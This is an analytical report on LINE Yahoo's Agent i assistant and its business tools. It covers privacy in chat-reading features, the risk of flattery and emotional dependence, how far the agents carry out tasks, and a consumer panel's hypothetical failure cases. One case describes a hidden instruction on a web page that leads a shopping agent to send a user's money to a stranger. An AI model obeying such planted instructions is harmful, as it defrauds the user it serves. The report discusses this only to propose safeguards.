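This matters little when Agent i is recommending a ball, but more when someone asks for advice about a sister's debts or a husband's drinking. The executive gave health and allergies as examples of information that Agent i does not store, and it is unclear whether debts would also count as sensitive. No one on the panel asked about relatives. Storing less detail would partly solve the problem. For example, Agent i could suggest the ball after recording only "interested in football equipment for young children", and not that the user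 has two sons.

### Features that read LINE chats

The cases so far involve what people tell Agent i themselves. LINE Yahoo has also announced AI features that read conversations between people, including many messages the user did not write. CoRRiENTE's *LINEに新機能「お願い」が登場。グループトークにAIを呼び出して相談できる* (2026) covers "Onegai" (roughly, "a favour, please"), the first of these features to become part of Agent i in LINE chats, and LINE AI Pet, a planned product. The table compares them with two earlier plans.

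| Feature | Status in early December 2026 | What it reads | Consent mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood Analysis | Announced in April, no date given | Earlier chat messages, to analyse relationships with friends | None |
| Chat and album videos | Prototype shown in August | Chat history and album photos | None |
| Onegai | Launched on 7 December | Up to the latest 300 text messages in a chat | The user has to review the terms and a consent notice on data use |
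| LINE AI Pet | Closed test, release planned for 2027 | LINE messages, to check and summarize them and help with replies | None |

Onegai works in group and one-on-one chats. ケータイ Watch's *LINEが新機能発表、会話の流れをくんでAIが答える「お願い」など* (2026) describes it as a way to use AI together with friends and family. A user taps a button or types "@Agent i" and makes a request, such as a plan for an overnight trip from Tokyo. Agent i looks through recent messages for the dates, budget and wishes people mentioned. It can also summarize the conversation, divide up the work for a year-end party or create a group icon.

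Agent i reads the chat only when someone calls it, and it posts its reply where everyone in the chat can see it. It doesn't work in OpenChat, LINE's chat rooms for people who share an interest, or in chats with LINE Official Accounts. The 300 messages are context in the sense used above, because Agent i reads them to answer one request. CoRRiENTE doesn't mention whether anything from them also goes into the user's memory.

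How far back 300 messages go depends on the chat. A busy group may write that many in an afternoon. If two friends exchange ten messages a week, a question about tonight's dinner could give Agent i access to 30 weeks of their conversation. Agent i is supposed to use only the messages it needs for the answer, but it has to search the others to identify them. A shorter limit, or a limit in days, would be safer for quiet chats and still enough for most requests.

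The consent step applies to the person who makes the request. CoRRiENTE does not describe any step in which the other members agree, or any setting that lets them keep Agent i out of a chat. One person in a group of five can therefore give Agent i access to what the other four have written. The others can see this only after Agent i has read the messages.

A reasonable defence of this design is that anyone in a group can already copy the conversation into another AI service without the others knowing, whereas with Onegai the others at least see the request and the answer. People who write in a group also accept that its members will read their messages. But they may not have accepted that a company's AI would read them too, and people writing in 2025 could not have taken Onegai into account.

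CoRRiENTE gives the example of someone who joins a group chat partway through and asks for a summary of what they missed. This is probably Onegai's most useful function, but if the 300 messages include some from before the newcomer joined, the summary could reveal what the others wrote for a smaller audience, such as their plans for the newcomer's birthday. Limiting the summary to messages that the person asking can already read would prevent this.

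Mood Analysis could be more intrusive. LINE Yahoo has described it in only one sentence, in the April release, saying it would analyse users' relationships with their friends and suggest conversations based on earlier messages. If only the user sees the suggestions, the friend won't know that the software has assessed the friendship, and can't see or correct the result. A friend who replies briefly because of a new baby might appear to be losing interest.

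The name Mood Analysis also suggests that the feature will try to detect emotions. Kato warned the panel that companies will also use emotion-reading technology for marketing, and may detect mood changes that people haven't noticed themselves. Kato was speaking about the technology in general, and the release does not mention using Mood Analysis for marketing.

In the August demonstration that CoRRiENTE attended, the video prototype used AI to analyse a chat history and pick out subjects that the people had often discussed. It then combined their actual messages, including one about arriving in Hong Kong and another about eating wonton noodles, with photos, captions and music. In a second example, it turned an album from a family trip to Kyoto into a video.

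To find the subjects that come up often, the software has to read far more than it shows. A long chat history may also contain arguments, bad news and messages from someone who has since died. The finished video is easy to send to other people, even if it includes a friend's message about noodles that was meant for one chat. LINE Yahoo planned to let people try the prototypes by the end of March 2027, so it may still add a way to ask the other people in the chat for permission. Showing them the video before anyone can share it would be a good start.

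The Japanese government was already questioning LINE Yahoo about personal data before Agent i existed. In its 2025 review, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) asked the company and other large platforms whether people can refuse targeted advertising when they create an account, and whether the companies still use their data for other purposes after they opt out. It also asked whether users can transfer information a company has generated from their data to another service, which would also be a good question to ask about Agent i's memory. The ministry had issued formal guidance to LINE Yahoo in 2024, after a data breach disclosed in 2023. The panel did not bring up this history when it questioned the executive about Agent i.

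### Emotional reliance and flattery

Otsuka was concerned about people who talk to Agent i about their relationships so much that those relationships suffer, and asked whether LINE Yahoo tries to prevent this when training the AI or designing the app.

The executive replied that the company uses prompts (here, standing instructions to the model) to limit excessive empathy and flattery. Flattery is a problem in relationship advice because the AI has only the user's side of the story. If a user describes an argument with a friend and the AI simply agrees that the friend was wrong, the user may feel better but be less willing to make up.

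Prompts are quick to write and change, but models don't always follow them. The executive's answer included no test results and didn't cover training. If Agent i uses models from outside providers, LINE Yahoo may have little influence over how they are trained. The company could still test Agent i by describing the same argument to it from each friend's point of view and checking whether it sides with both.

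Agent i also declines to answer some sensitive questions, and the executive said that it doesn't try to keep every conversation going. This limit is sensible because LINE Yahoo could benefit from longer conversations. But people who ask about something serious may need help more than most users do, and the executive did not mention whether Agent i directs them to a helpline or another person when it refuses.

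The executive said that LINE Yahoo watches for signs of excessive dependence and had not seen any severely dependent users. This is mildly reassuring, but it rests entirely on the company's own monitoring, and the executive didn't define severe dependence or say what the signs are. Agent i was also only three months old, and dependence can take longer than that to develop. LINE Yahoo has a reason to set a high threshold for dependence, because frequent use may be a warning sign but is also what a company wants from a new product.

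Complaints are unlikely to show whether users rely too much on Agent i. Kato cited a survey in which only about 3% of consumers who were unhappy with a contract complained, and people who rely too much on an AI may not think anything is wrong. Nomura, another panel member, worried that people who know little about AI could become dependent without realising that it was exploiting them. An independent group could regularly survey users about how often they turn to Agent i instead of a friend, and whether they find it hard to stop.

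Nomura also asked whether people who get used to an agreeable AI will expect the same from human shop staff. The executive said LINE Yahoo had not discussed this enough to have an official position.

These concerns apply even more to LINE AI Pet, a character that will talk with users aloud. CoRRiENTE reports that LINE Yahoo wants it to be a partner that stays close to the user, and is using feedback from the closed test to improve its quality and safety. A talking pet is likely to appeal to children, and Kato had told the panel about a May 2026 report by European consumer groups, which found that the risks of AI companions are especially pronounced in childhood. The executive said Agent i should keep an appropriate distance from its users, which will be harder with a product designed to feel close to them.

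## From giving answers to carrying out tasks

A wrong answer from Agent i usually does no harm until the user acts on it. The user loses that safeguard when the software itself sends the message, books the table or pays the shop.

### Five levels of execution

Companies use "carrying out tasks" for very different things, so it helps to distinguish five levels. Suppose a fan wants a ticket for a concert:

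1. Answering: the fan asks when tickets go on sale and gets a date.
2. Monitoring: the software keeps checking and notifies the fan when sales open.
3. Preparing: the software picks a seat and fills in the order form, but the fan presses the button to buy.
4. Acting after confirmation: the software shows the fan a seat and a price, and buys the ticket once the fan agrees.
5. Acting without asking: the software buys any ticket below a price limit that the fan set earlier, and reports the purchase afterwards.

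The fan approves the purchase whether the software only prepares the order or also places it after confirmation. If it only prepares the order, the fan finishes on the shop's own page and can see the seller, the total and the conditions. But a fan who confirms an order for the software to place may see only the software's summary, which could be wrong.

The table gives the highest level that each feature seems to reach.

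| Feature | Status in early December 2026 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Most Domain Agents, including Shopping | Available | Answering |
| Onegai, in LINE chats | Available since 7 December | Answering |
| Task function | Available since 11 September | Monitoring |
| Scheduling agent | Available through LINE Labs since October | Preparing, or acting after confirmation |
| Web guidance | Prototype | Answering |
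| Alarm and news tracking | Prototypes | Monitoring |
| Screenshots and calendar | Prototypes | Preparing |
| Booking, buying and follow-up through LINE Official Accounts | Planned, no date | Acting, with or without confirmation |

### The June deadline

In its April release, LY Corporation said it planned to launch a feature for "the handling of complex tasks on behalf of users" around June 2026. Several other features arrived by the end of June, including recipes from photos, the Finance agent and the ready-made sets of products. The comparison feature on Yahoo! Shopping had come in May. All of these features provide information or suggestions rather than carrying out complex tasks.

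The executive's statement at the hearing on 17 July 2026 also suggests that LINE Yahoo missed the date. The feature should already have been running by then, but according to the 消費者委員会 minutes, the executive described managing and carrying out complex tasks as something the company was aiming for.

The task function came out on 11 September, more than ten weeks after the end of June. Watching for news about a keyword is not a complex task, so the function fits the April promise only in name. The scheduling agent fits the promise much better because it has to deal with several people and their calendars. LINE Yahoo had listed that agent among the features due by June and released it in early October.

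LINE Yahoo had relaxed that date before it passed. On 5 June, it gave a target of June to September for releasing its scheduling and finance prototypes, as reported in Washinmura's *LY Corp. Expands AI Agent Prototyping Task Force for Agent i Development* (2026). The finance prototype met both dates, while the scheduling prototype missed the later one by a few days.

The features that answer questions therefore came roughly on time, while those that carry out tasks came late. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. A recipe agent needs a photo and a model that can recognise food. A scheduling agent needs access to a calendar, a way to contact other people, and a plan for when one of them doesn't reply.

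Booking and payment seem to be further away. A slide 葭沢 showed the panel included booking, purchase and follow-up under Agent i's "execution", but its title was roughly "Concept and the value we aim to provide". The launches reported between September and early December cover notifications, scheduling, a standalone app and help in group chats, and none of the reports mentions Agent i booking or paying for anything. One of the 40 Domain Agents may have a small booking function that attracted no attention, although LINE Yahoo would have good reason to advertise it.

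Even LINE Yahoo's description of its longer-term plans doesn't commit it to agents that make purchases themselves. Late in 2025, the company told business partners that it was forming a platform on which AI agents "autonomously guide customers through purchases, reservations, and various conversions", according to Travel Voice. An agent can guide someone through a purchase by preparing the order and leaving the last step to them.

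### How the task function works

The task function, which monitors information the user has chosen, worked at launch in the LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN apps and on the mobile Yahoo! JAPAN website, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフーの「Agent i」、AIが自律的に情報収集する「タスク機能」リリース* (2026).

To track a price, the user names a product, and the software checks its price repeatedly and posts a notice when it falls. The task then counts as complete, and the user has to decide whether to buy and place the order.

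Keyword alerts and price alerts are much older than language models. A model could improve them by interpreting requests in ordinary words and filtering out irrelevant results. For example, someone who follows a singer with a common name could ask for news about the singer only. It is unclear how much better Agent i is at this than an ordinary alert, but LINE Yahoo could find out by running both on the same requests for a month.

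The main risk is a missed alert. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a missed alert goes unnoticed, and people who trust the function will stop checking for themselves. The interval between checks also matters, since a daily check would be enough for a rice cooker but useless for concert tickets that sell out in ten minutes. CoRRiENTE describes the checking as continuous but gives no interval.

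### How the scheduling agent works

LINE Yahoo outlined the scheduling feature in April as a sequence that starts from the user's calendar:

1. The AI proposes the best candidate dates.
2. It asks the participants which dates suit them.
3. It adjusts the plan to their answers.
4. It settles the date.

The version launched in October helps people agree on dates with friends, and ケータイ Watch describes it as AI that handles the arranging on the user's behalf. It can also suggest replies based on a calendar, which apparently means that a friend who is asked about dates can send the suggested reply without looking up each one.

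Whether this counts as preparing or acting depends on who sends the messages. If the user has to press "send" on each question, the agent only prepares. If the user approves the list of dates once and the agent then contacts four friends, collects their answers and announces the result, the agent acts after confirmation. This would be the first part of LINE Yahoo's plan in which it does so. The April description suggests that the agent will act, since it has the AI contacting the participants itself.

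Scheduling is a sensible first task for an agent to carry out. It is tedious for people, who exchange a lot of messages to make one small decision, and mistakes are easy to fix, whereas a wrong payment is much harder to undo. If the agent picks a Thursday when someone has a dentist's appointment, that person can object and the group can choose another day.

But the agent is hard to find, because LINE Yahoo offers it through LINE Labs, where LINE releases features early. People who look there are probably more often enthusiasts than beginners. LINE Yahoo may therefore learn from the launch whether the software works, but not much about whether beginners would trust it to write to their friends.

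### The August prototypes

On 28 August, LINE Yahoo showed the press eight prototypes. Three make videos, including from LINE chats. The other five, which CoRRiENTE saw demonstrated, are more relevant to carrying out tasks.

The alarm wakes the user and then shows the day's appointments and the weather. In the demonstration, it found an entry for going to the office and suggested a time to leave home. It also recommended clothes for a warm, rainy day, including a T-shirt and light, breathable trousers.

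The screenshot manager analyses the pictures on a phone. Many people take a screenshot of something they need later, such as a flight time, and then forget about it. The prototype found two possible appointments among saved travel documents and offered to add one of them, an immigration application, to the calendar. In another example, it identified a pair of trainers from a screenshot and linked to shops, including Yahoo! Shopping.

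The news tracker follows a story after the user taps a button. The demonstration tracked news about a new film in the anime series *Madoka Magica*. The task function, launched two weeks later, does nearly the same for keywords, so it may be the form in which this prototype first reached users.

The web guide places instructions on top of a web page. On Yahoo! Mail, it framed the right button and added a speech bubble reading "Click here!" It is meant for people who are unsure how to use a website, so it is probably the best match for Agent i's intended users. Users stay in control and may learn to do the task themselves. The guide is also a step toward carrying out tasks, because software that can reliably find the right button needs little more to press it.

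The calendar prototype takes appointments found by the screenshot manager and works out what the user has to do before and after them. A trip could lead to a list of preparations and then a shopping list.

These prototypes depend much less on instructions than the launch version of Agent i did. CoRRiENTE points out that they use information on the phone and the user's activity in existing services to predict what the user might need next. Whether an agent acts without being asked is separate from the five levels, since an alarm that offers unrequested advice about clothes only gives information, while an agent that buys a ticket on command spends money.

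Linking the prototypes makes them more useful but also lets errors spread. Suppose the software reads a screenshot, enters the date, plans the preparations and writes the shopping list, and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps will be right only about 81% of the time. A misread flight date is the worst case, because every later step could be sensible but for the wrong day. The prototype offers to add an entry instead of adding it silently, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake early.

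### Prizes and deadlines for developers

Some of these ideas come from a competition among LINE Yahoo's staff, the AI Agent Prototyping Task Force. According to Washinmura, the first round ran from 2 March to 30 April 2026. The scheduling prototype won the first prize of 10 million yen, and the finance prototype won the second prize of 5 million yen. The third prize was 3 million yen, finalists received 1 million, and completing a prototype earned 500,000.

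On 20 April, LINE Yahoo announced scheduling and finance features for June. The competition that produced the two prototypes still had ten days to run, so the software was probably still at the prototype stage. This may explain why scheduling was late.

For the second round, LINE Yahoo raised the total prize money to 50 million yen and added 50,000 yen a month for each participant. Applications closed in early July and the results were due by the end of the month. The eight prototypes appeared four weeks later, so some may have been entries, but this is a guess based on the timing.

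The monthly payment is a useful addition because it rewards people who work on something difficult and don't win. Prizes alone favour prototypes that look good in a demonstration. A scheduling agent can do well with four invented friends who all reply at once, but real friends ignore the message, change their minds or answer "probably".

The company-wide task force planned for 1 September was to use AI-driven development to reach its target of a month and a half at best. For comparison, the Finance agent came out two months after the first round of the competition ended, and the scheduling agent followed after more than five.

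A month and a half may be enough for an agent that suggests clothes or recipes, but it is a risky target for one that spends money, because rare errors take a lot of testing to find. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one order out of a thousand, a test of 100 orders has about a 90% chance of missing it. LINE Yahoo would need roughly 3,000 test orders for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. With millions of users, the same error rate would cause serious mistakes every day.

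### Agents that already buy things

Other companies have gone further. At the July 2026 hearing, Kato told the panel that Amazon's AI could already make purchases and handle scheduling, and that OpenAI reportedly had software that shopped online by itself.

Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They had launched in September for more expensive subscriptions. Dots can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. This puts them at one of the top two levels, depending on whether they ask before each action.

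Meta's rival agent, Muse, shows how quickly people will sign up for a personal agent. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). The figure doesn't show how many people let an agent buy things for them, since letting software spend money takes much more trust than setting up an account.

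In early December 2026, Agent i was two or three levels behind Dots for purchases. It could notify someone that a rice cooker had become cheaper, but they still had to buy it themselves.

LINE Yahoo also plans to handle purchases differently. Dots work through the user's own accounts, so they can in principle use any service the user can. LINE Yahoo wants to connect Agent i to LINE Official Accounts, which would limit it to businesses that take part. This is less flexible but could be safer. The business would already be identified, and the agent could send a booking through a fixed channel instead of reading an unfamiliar web page to find out where to pay.

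The delay is not necessarily a mistake, because beginners may be the least likely to notice a wrong order, and LINE Yahoo would be offering purchases inside an app that most of the country uses. But the company chose the June date itself, so the delay seems to come from optimistic planning more than caution.

### Three ways delegation can fail

Kato's hypothetical cases are a good test for the features LINE Yahoo wants to add. Kato adapted them to Japan from scenarios under discussion internationally. When Maruyama asked in writing whether anything like them had happened abroad, Kato replied that Consumers International was still investigating and that the scenarios were seen as a problem internationally, but cited no real incident. The cases can therefore be used to work out what safeguards would have to cover, but not how often such failures occur.

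In the insurance case, a man gives his agent standing rules for his car insurance and other regular contracts. The agent should cancel any service whose price rises by more than 10%, switch to a competitor if one has better ratings and costs less, and not share his personal data with third parties. When his insurer raises the premium, the agent changes insurers and tells him afterwards.

Leaving aside his ban on sharing data, it is hard to call this a malfunction, because his rules allowed the switch. But under those rules the agent compared providers only by price and ratings, and a cheaper policy may pay out less after an accident or exclude his daughter from driving the car. He might have noticed this if the agent had shown him the two policies side by side. Allowing a category of contracts is much weaker consent than agreeing to a particular one.

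Liability is also unclear. If he has an accident that only the old policy would have covered, the agent's provider can cite his rules, and the new insurer can cite a contract that looks valid. Requiring confirmation for every change of insurer would prevent most of these problems and would be little trouble for him, since he could look at the offer that evening.

The returns case is different because confirmation would not have helped. A man buys a laptop with a faulty screen and leaves the return and refund to his agent. The agent files the request and contacts the seller's customer service, but makes a mistake and misses the seller's deadline for completing the procedure. The man would have approved every step, but the agent could not have asked him to approve the one it left out.

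He needed a warning while there was still time, such as a message three days before the deadline listing what he still had to do. Kato asked at what point a person should have taken over. He showed the panel a chart by an association of consumer affairs professionals that separates the decisions an AI can make in a company's own customer service from those that need a person. A consumer's agent needs a similar rule, and an approaching deadline is an obvious trigger for bringing in a person.

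Kato also asked who is responsible and where the man could take the dispute. The seller did nothing wrong if its deadline was reasonable and its instructions were clear. It would be fairest for the agent's provider to cover the lost refund, because its software made the mistake and the man had no way of knowing about it.

This case is relevant to LINE Yahoo's plans. The executive told the panel that the company would like Agent i to help after a purchase too, for example when a product hasn't arrived or the shop has sent the wrong one. The executive also accepted responsibility for the answers Agent i generates, but nobody at the hearing asked who would be responsible if it failed to complete a return.

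In the third case, a woman gives her agent instructions by voice because typing on a small screen is difficult, and her payment service transfers money as soon as she says "yes". She asks for a case of the cheapest cooking oil. One of the pages the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a particular account, and the agent mistakes it for part of the order. When it asks her to confirm the payment, she says "yes" as usual, so the money goes to a stranger and she never receives the oil.

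The agent did ask for confirmation here, but this made no difference because the woman thought she was approving a purchase of cooking oil, not a transfer to an account she had never heard of. A confirmation protects people only if it includes the facts that could be wrong, in this case the recipient. The payment service should supply the recipient's name from its own records, because an agent misled by a false instruction will also write a false summary. The service could also block voice approval for the first payment to any new recipient.

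The woman's "yes" creates another problem when something goes wrong. Tanaka said at the hearing that people tend to blame themselves for an agent's mistakes because they gave the final "yes". Tanaka added that each loss may look too small to report, even though the losses add up. If an agent with a million users made a 300-yen mistake for one user in a hundred, the total would be 3 million yen, and perhaps hardly anyone would complain.

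Frequent confirmations make this worse, because people who approve ten harmless requests a day stop reading them. It would be better to ask rarely and in detail. An agent could reorder the usual milk without asking, but request confirmation when an action involves a new recipient, a new contract or an unusually large amount.

### Leaving the final choice to the consumer

LINE Yahoo says Agent i supports the comparison and the consumer decides whether to buy. Sakashita, who had read the company's slides, wrote that this approach was one answer to Kato's concerns, but that questions remained about neutrality and whether the information is correct.

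The position accurately describes Agent i in 2026, since the software apparently can't buy anything. If LINE Yahoo also applied it to later versions, they couldn't act without asking, at least for purchases, and the insurance switch would need the man's approval. That would make the agent somewhat less convenient, because one attraction of an agent is that it can handle boring renewals while its user does something else.

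The position helps less in the other two cases. Completing a return involves no decision to buy, and the woman who ordered cooking oil did make the final choice. Defences against hidden instructions would matter more to her, but Maruyama asked in writing whether they were already in place and got no specific answer.

Sakashita also wrote that it was time to discuss the outline of new rules for agents, including how far an agent's authority to act for someone extends, whether the law should require a person to make the final check, and who must explain a high-risk transaction. Requiring a final check would make LINE Yahoo's present policy compulsory for its competitors as well, which could suit the company. To protect someone like the woman in the payment case, the rule would also have to specify what the person sees before agreeing.

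The panel reached no conclusions on 17 July. Kozuka said it would continue discussing both presentations at later sessions, and the secretariat had not yet set a date for the next one. If the panel questions LINE Yahoo again, it could ask whether the company's responsibility for Agent i's answers will extend to the orders and bookings the agent makes, preferably before the first ordering or booking feature is released.

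## The versions for shops and companies

Agent i can only book a table if the restaurant can receive and confirm the booking. LINE Yahoo announced two products for businesses alongside the consumer service in April 2026. LINE OA (Official Account) AI Mode lets a business create an AI agent that talks to its customers. Agent i Biz talks to the business itself and helps with its advertising and customer messages. For example, a hair salon's customers might ask an agent made with AI Mode about Saturday appointments, while the salon's owner might ask Agent i Biz why fewer people are opening the salon's messages.

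### LINE OA AI Mode

LY Corporation planned to introduce AI Mode from around summer 2026. In its April release, the company promised only that businesses could create agents easily and that the agents would adapt to each user's needs and circumstances.

Businesses on LINE can already automate some replies with AI Chatbot (Beta). According to a LINE help page, it picks the best answer from a list of questions and answers that the business has registered. It can draft the list from PDFs and images, and suggests improvements based on how customers use it.

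A fixed list of answers can handle "Do you have parking?" but not "Do you have a table for five at seven on Friday?", because the second answer depends on the bookings at that moment. An agent connected to the booking system could check and, if seven is full, offer half past eight. This is probably the most useful thing AI Mode could add. It would also remove a safeguard, because a business can read every answer on a list in advance, while an agent writes new ones and might promise a table or a discount that doesn't exist.

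AI Mode had apparently not opened to businesses in general by early December 2026, about three months after the end of summer. The trade site Web担当者Forum reported the launch of Agent i Biz in October. Three weeks later, *検索から「AI相談」へ変わる購買行動* (四谷, 2026), on the same site, described automatic customer service on Official Accounts as part of a new concept. This suggests the service had not yet launched, but it isn't conclusive, because the same description covers an AI agent that users can consult, which Agent i had offered since April. LINE Yahoo may also be testing AI Mode with a few chosen businesses. The company does not appear to have published a price or any customer numbers.

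LINE plans two products in Taiwan that resemble the Japanese pair, but the Taiwanese dates don't apply to Japan. According to 三立新聞網's *讓對話帶動生意！LINE官方帳號邁入AI代理時代 這時推AI代理平台* (2026), LINE will start testing an agent platform for Official Accounts with brands in Taiwan at the end of 2026 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. It plans to follow this with a "LINE Biz Agent", which would take a business goal and coordinate LINE's business tools to reach it.

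### Agent i Biz

Agent i Biz did launch, nearly two months after its August target. Reports appeared on 27 and 28 October, around LINE Yahoo's annual conference for business customers. GameBusiness.jp's *LINEヤフーが法人向けAIエージェント「Agent i Biz」提供開始、広告とLINE公式アカウントの運用を対話で支援* (2026) lists four functions, which businesses use by chatting in a dedicated web app:

- Market and customer analysis, which uses aggregated search data to show what people want to know about a type of product
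- Help with LINE Official Accounts, which summarizes new followers, opened messages and responses, and sets out options for the next message
- Help with LINE Yahoo's advertising, which summarizes results and points to possible improvements
- Answers to questions about rules, such as which advertisements LINE Yahoo accepts

The search data is the most distinctive part, since other companies' analysis tools don't have it. A bakery could find out in October which Christmas cakes people are starting to search for. But aggregated data may be a poor guide to demand on one street, so a small shop would still need to compare it with its own sales.

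In April, LY Corporation promised "end-to-end support from strategy formulation to execution". As GameBusiness.jp describes them, the four functions cover the strategy but leave most of the execution to the business, whose owner apparently still has to send the message or change the advertisement. LY Corporation's plans in late 2025 were more ambitious. Travel Voice reported that an agent in the company's management screens would act autonomously on marketers' needs, and that software would design a campaign, including its creative material and target audience, from a budget and a goal.

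*LINEヤフーが法人向けAIエージェント「Agent i Biz」を提供開始、広告・販促の日々の運用を支援* (小島, 2026) similarly describes a chat service for market analysis, planning, improving advertising and running an Official Account. "Running" could mean that the software does some of the work itself, but the more detailed list suggests that it mainly advises.

How much a business gets from Agent i Biz depends on its setup. It needs a Business ID, LINE Yahoo's common login for companies, and then has to complete four steps:

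1. Verify the organisation in Business Manager, LINE Yahoo's administration tool.
2. Accept the terms of use for Agent i Biz.
3. Connect the organisation to its advertising or Official Account.
4. Have permission to use that account's management screen.

The first two steps unlock only the chat. Agent i Biz can use the business's own results only after all four are complete, so the salon owner who wants to know about unopened messages has to finish them all. The permissions are sensible because they stop unauthorised people from asking the AI for the figures. But GameBusiness.jp describes the target customers as small and medium-sized businesses with nobody dedicated to this work, and these businesses are the most likely to give up halfway through.

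GameBusiness.jp reports that Agent i Biz is free to use, but later that LINE Yahoo's release doesn't disclose a price. The second remark may refer to the planned additions listed just before it. These include an Official Account for Agent i Biz itself and a connection through the MCP standard, which would let a company's own AI agent query LINE Yahoo's data directly.

Agent i Biz gives free advice, but LINE Yahoo sells advertising and so has an interest in the service recommending more of it. One way to check whether the advice is biased would be to give Agent i Biz the results of several campaigns that lost money and count how often it suggests spending less. LINE Yahoo has not reported how many businesses use the service or whether their results improve. The service was only about six weeks old in early December.

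### Why the July statement about work still holds

At the July 2026 hearing, the executive said LINE Yahoo had no concrete plans for AI for work inside companies. This seems odd, because the company had announced Agent i Biz three months earlier.

According to the minutes from 消費者委員会, Magome asked which parts of life Agent i was mainly for and mentioned wanting to use it at work. In response, the executive discussed the consumer service and office tasks, such as an employee writing up a meeting or preparing a budget. Agent i Biz is instead meant to help LINE Yahoo's business customers use the company's advertising and Official Accounts.

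Taken literally, the statement was still too broad, since a marketing manager who checks campaign results with Agent i Biz is using AI at work. But nothing indicates that LINE Yahoo had changed its plans or was hiding a product it had already announced. By October it hadn't reported a general office assistant, so the narrower reading fits what it released.

### Official Accounts as a source of facts

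LINE has over three million Official Accounts in Japan, according to its business site, and more than a million businesses use them, according to the April release. Both figures can be right if some companies have several accounts, such as one per branch, or if the larger figure includes accounts no longer in use. The lower figure is the better guide to how many businesses Agent i could reach, although it includes many that take no bookings.

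The executive told the panel that LINE Yahoo intends its AI to prioritize the information on these accounts. The executive also said both sides would benefit, with businesses supplying reliable facts and Agent i making it easier for users to buy, book or visit.

Some facts about a business go out of date faster than others. A restaurant's address may stay the same for twenty years, but its opening hours change around New Year, and its last free table can be taken within a minute. Agent i could take the address from an account's profile, but it needs a live connection to the booking system to check for free tables, and to a shop's systems to check stock. Each of the million accounts could have such a connection, and most of the work of connecting them may still lie ahead.

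Official information is also more reliable on some subjects than others. A restaurant's page is a good source for its opening hours if it is kept up to date, but a poor source for how its food compares with that of other restaurants in the area.

Businesses may wait to connect until Agent i brings them customers, while users may not bother with it until it can book most places. Suppose one restaurant in ten is connected and Agent i suggests three regardless of whether they are connected. The user would have only about a 27% chance of being able to book at least one of them through Agent i. LINE Yahoo can overcome this problem more easily than a start-up could, because businesses already have accounts with it.

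The company has also been preparing to recruit restaurants and beauty salons in person. In April, the software supplier UPWARD (2026) announced that LINE Yahoo had adopted UPWARD's AI agent for field sales staff, to help sign up businesses from a market of more than 800,000 restaurants and salons. LINE Yahoo planned to launch two services for them from June, LINE Restaurant Plus and LINE Beauty Plus. The announcement came before then, so it doesn't show whether they launched on time.

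### A restaurant booking from question to follow-up

The table shows how booking a Friday dinner with four friends could work if LINE Yahoo completes its plans.

| Step | What happens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evening | The scheduling agent helps the friends agree on a date | Available through LINE Labs |
| Finding a restaurant | Agent i suggests places that suit the group | Available |
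| Checking the facts | Agent i looks up the opening hours and menu on the restaurant's Official Account | Planned |
| Finding a table | The restaurant's agent checks its bookings and offers a time | Planned, needs AI Mode or something similar |
| Booking | The user approves and the restaurant confirms | Planned in Agent i, possible by phone |
| Changing the booking | The user tells the agent that only four people are coming | Planned in Agent i, possible by phone |
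| Follow-up | The agent sends a reminder and helps if something goes wrong | Planned |

LINE Yahoo already sells software that handles the restaurant's side of the booking, but customers reach it by phone. ケータイ Watch's *LINE、飲食店の電話予約をAIが代行する「LINE AI予約」開始 月額1万円から* (2026) reports the full launch in October of LINE AI Yoyaku ("LINE AI Booking"), which answers a restaurant's phone around the clock and takes, changes and cancels bookings. There is no setup fee, the first month is free, and monthly plans start at 10,000 yen. If a restaurant makes 1,000 yen from each guest after costs, ten extra guests a month cover the cheapest plan. That seems realistic for a restaurant that misses calls during the dinner rush.

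So a user might find a restaurant by chatting with one LINE Yahoo AI, then have to phone the restaurant and repeat everything to another LINE Yahoo AI. Connecting the two would be an obvious next step, since the phone service must already have a way to record bookings.

LINE Yahoo has not explained how Agent i would communicate with a restaurant's agent. Agent i could ask that agent directly for a table and report back to the user, or it could open the restaurant's LINE chat and let the user continue there. Asking directly would be more convenient, especially for comparing several restaurants, but the user would see only Agent i's version of the conversation. Opening the chat would fit the company's 2025 plan better. According to Travel Voice, LINE Yahoo wanted to combine a business's separate customer communication channels in its Official Account, where people would consult the brand's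 agent first.

Either way, if the restaurant also takes reservations on paper or through other websites, an agent without access to them could give the same table to two groups. The restaurant could prevent this by keeping all its bookings in one system or by setting aside a few tables for LINE bookings.

Details can also get lost between two agents. If the user mentions a shellfish allergy to Agent i and the message to the restaurant leaves it out, the restaurant won't know about it. A short confirmation in the LINE chat, with the date, time, number of guests and any allergies, would let the user and the restaurant spot the mistake before Friday. It would also help settle who was responsible if they missed it.

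### Connect One as a "business OS"

Connect One is LINE Yahoo's plan to combine its services for businesses on one platform. The company presented it as a future "business OS" at the BIZ Conference in Tokyo on 27 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、統合基盤「Connect One」を“ビジネスOS”へ* (2026).

The term has no fixed meaning. On a phone, the operating system gives every app access to the same clock, contacts and permissions. A business equivalent would presumably let a restaurant enter its opening hours and bookings once and use them in its Official Account, its advertisements and its AI agent. This would help Agent i. The executive told the panel in July that the methods for supplying data differed between online shopping and local shops.

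LINE Yahoo has done some of the groundwork. It introduced the common Business ID in June 2025 and planned to merge its LINE and Yahoo! advertising systems in spring 2026. The merger probably went ahead, since GameBusiness.jp refers to a single "LINE Yahoo Ads" in October. But a shared login is much easier to build than a shared record of free tables. A good test of the "business OS" would be to change a restaurant's holiday hours in one place and see how long Agent i keeps giving the old ones.

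LINE Yahoo also presented "LINE My App", a concept for letting businesses build apps without writing code. A restaurant could perhaps use it to make a booking form with boxes for the date, time and number of guests. For a simple reservation, a form may well be better than a conversation because it is quicker and harder to misunderstand. An AI agent could fill in the same form for users who prefer to chat.

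### ActEngine AI is a separate product

LINE Plus, a group company in South Korea, also offers ActEngine AI, a platform on which companies in Asia and elsewhere can build agents for their own customer service and sales. LINE Plus announced it on 12 March 2026, more than five weeks before Agent i, and the April release about Agent i doesn't mention it.

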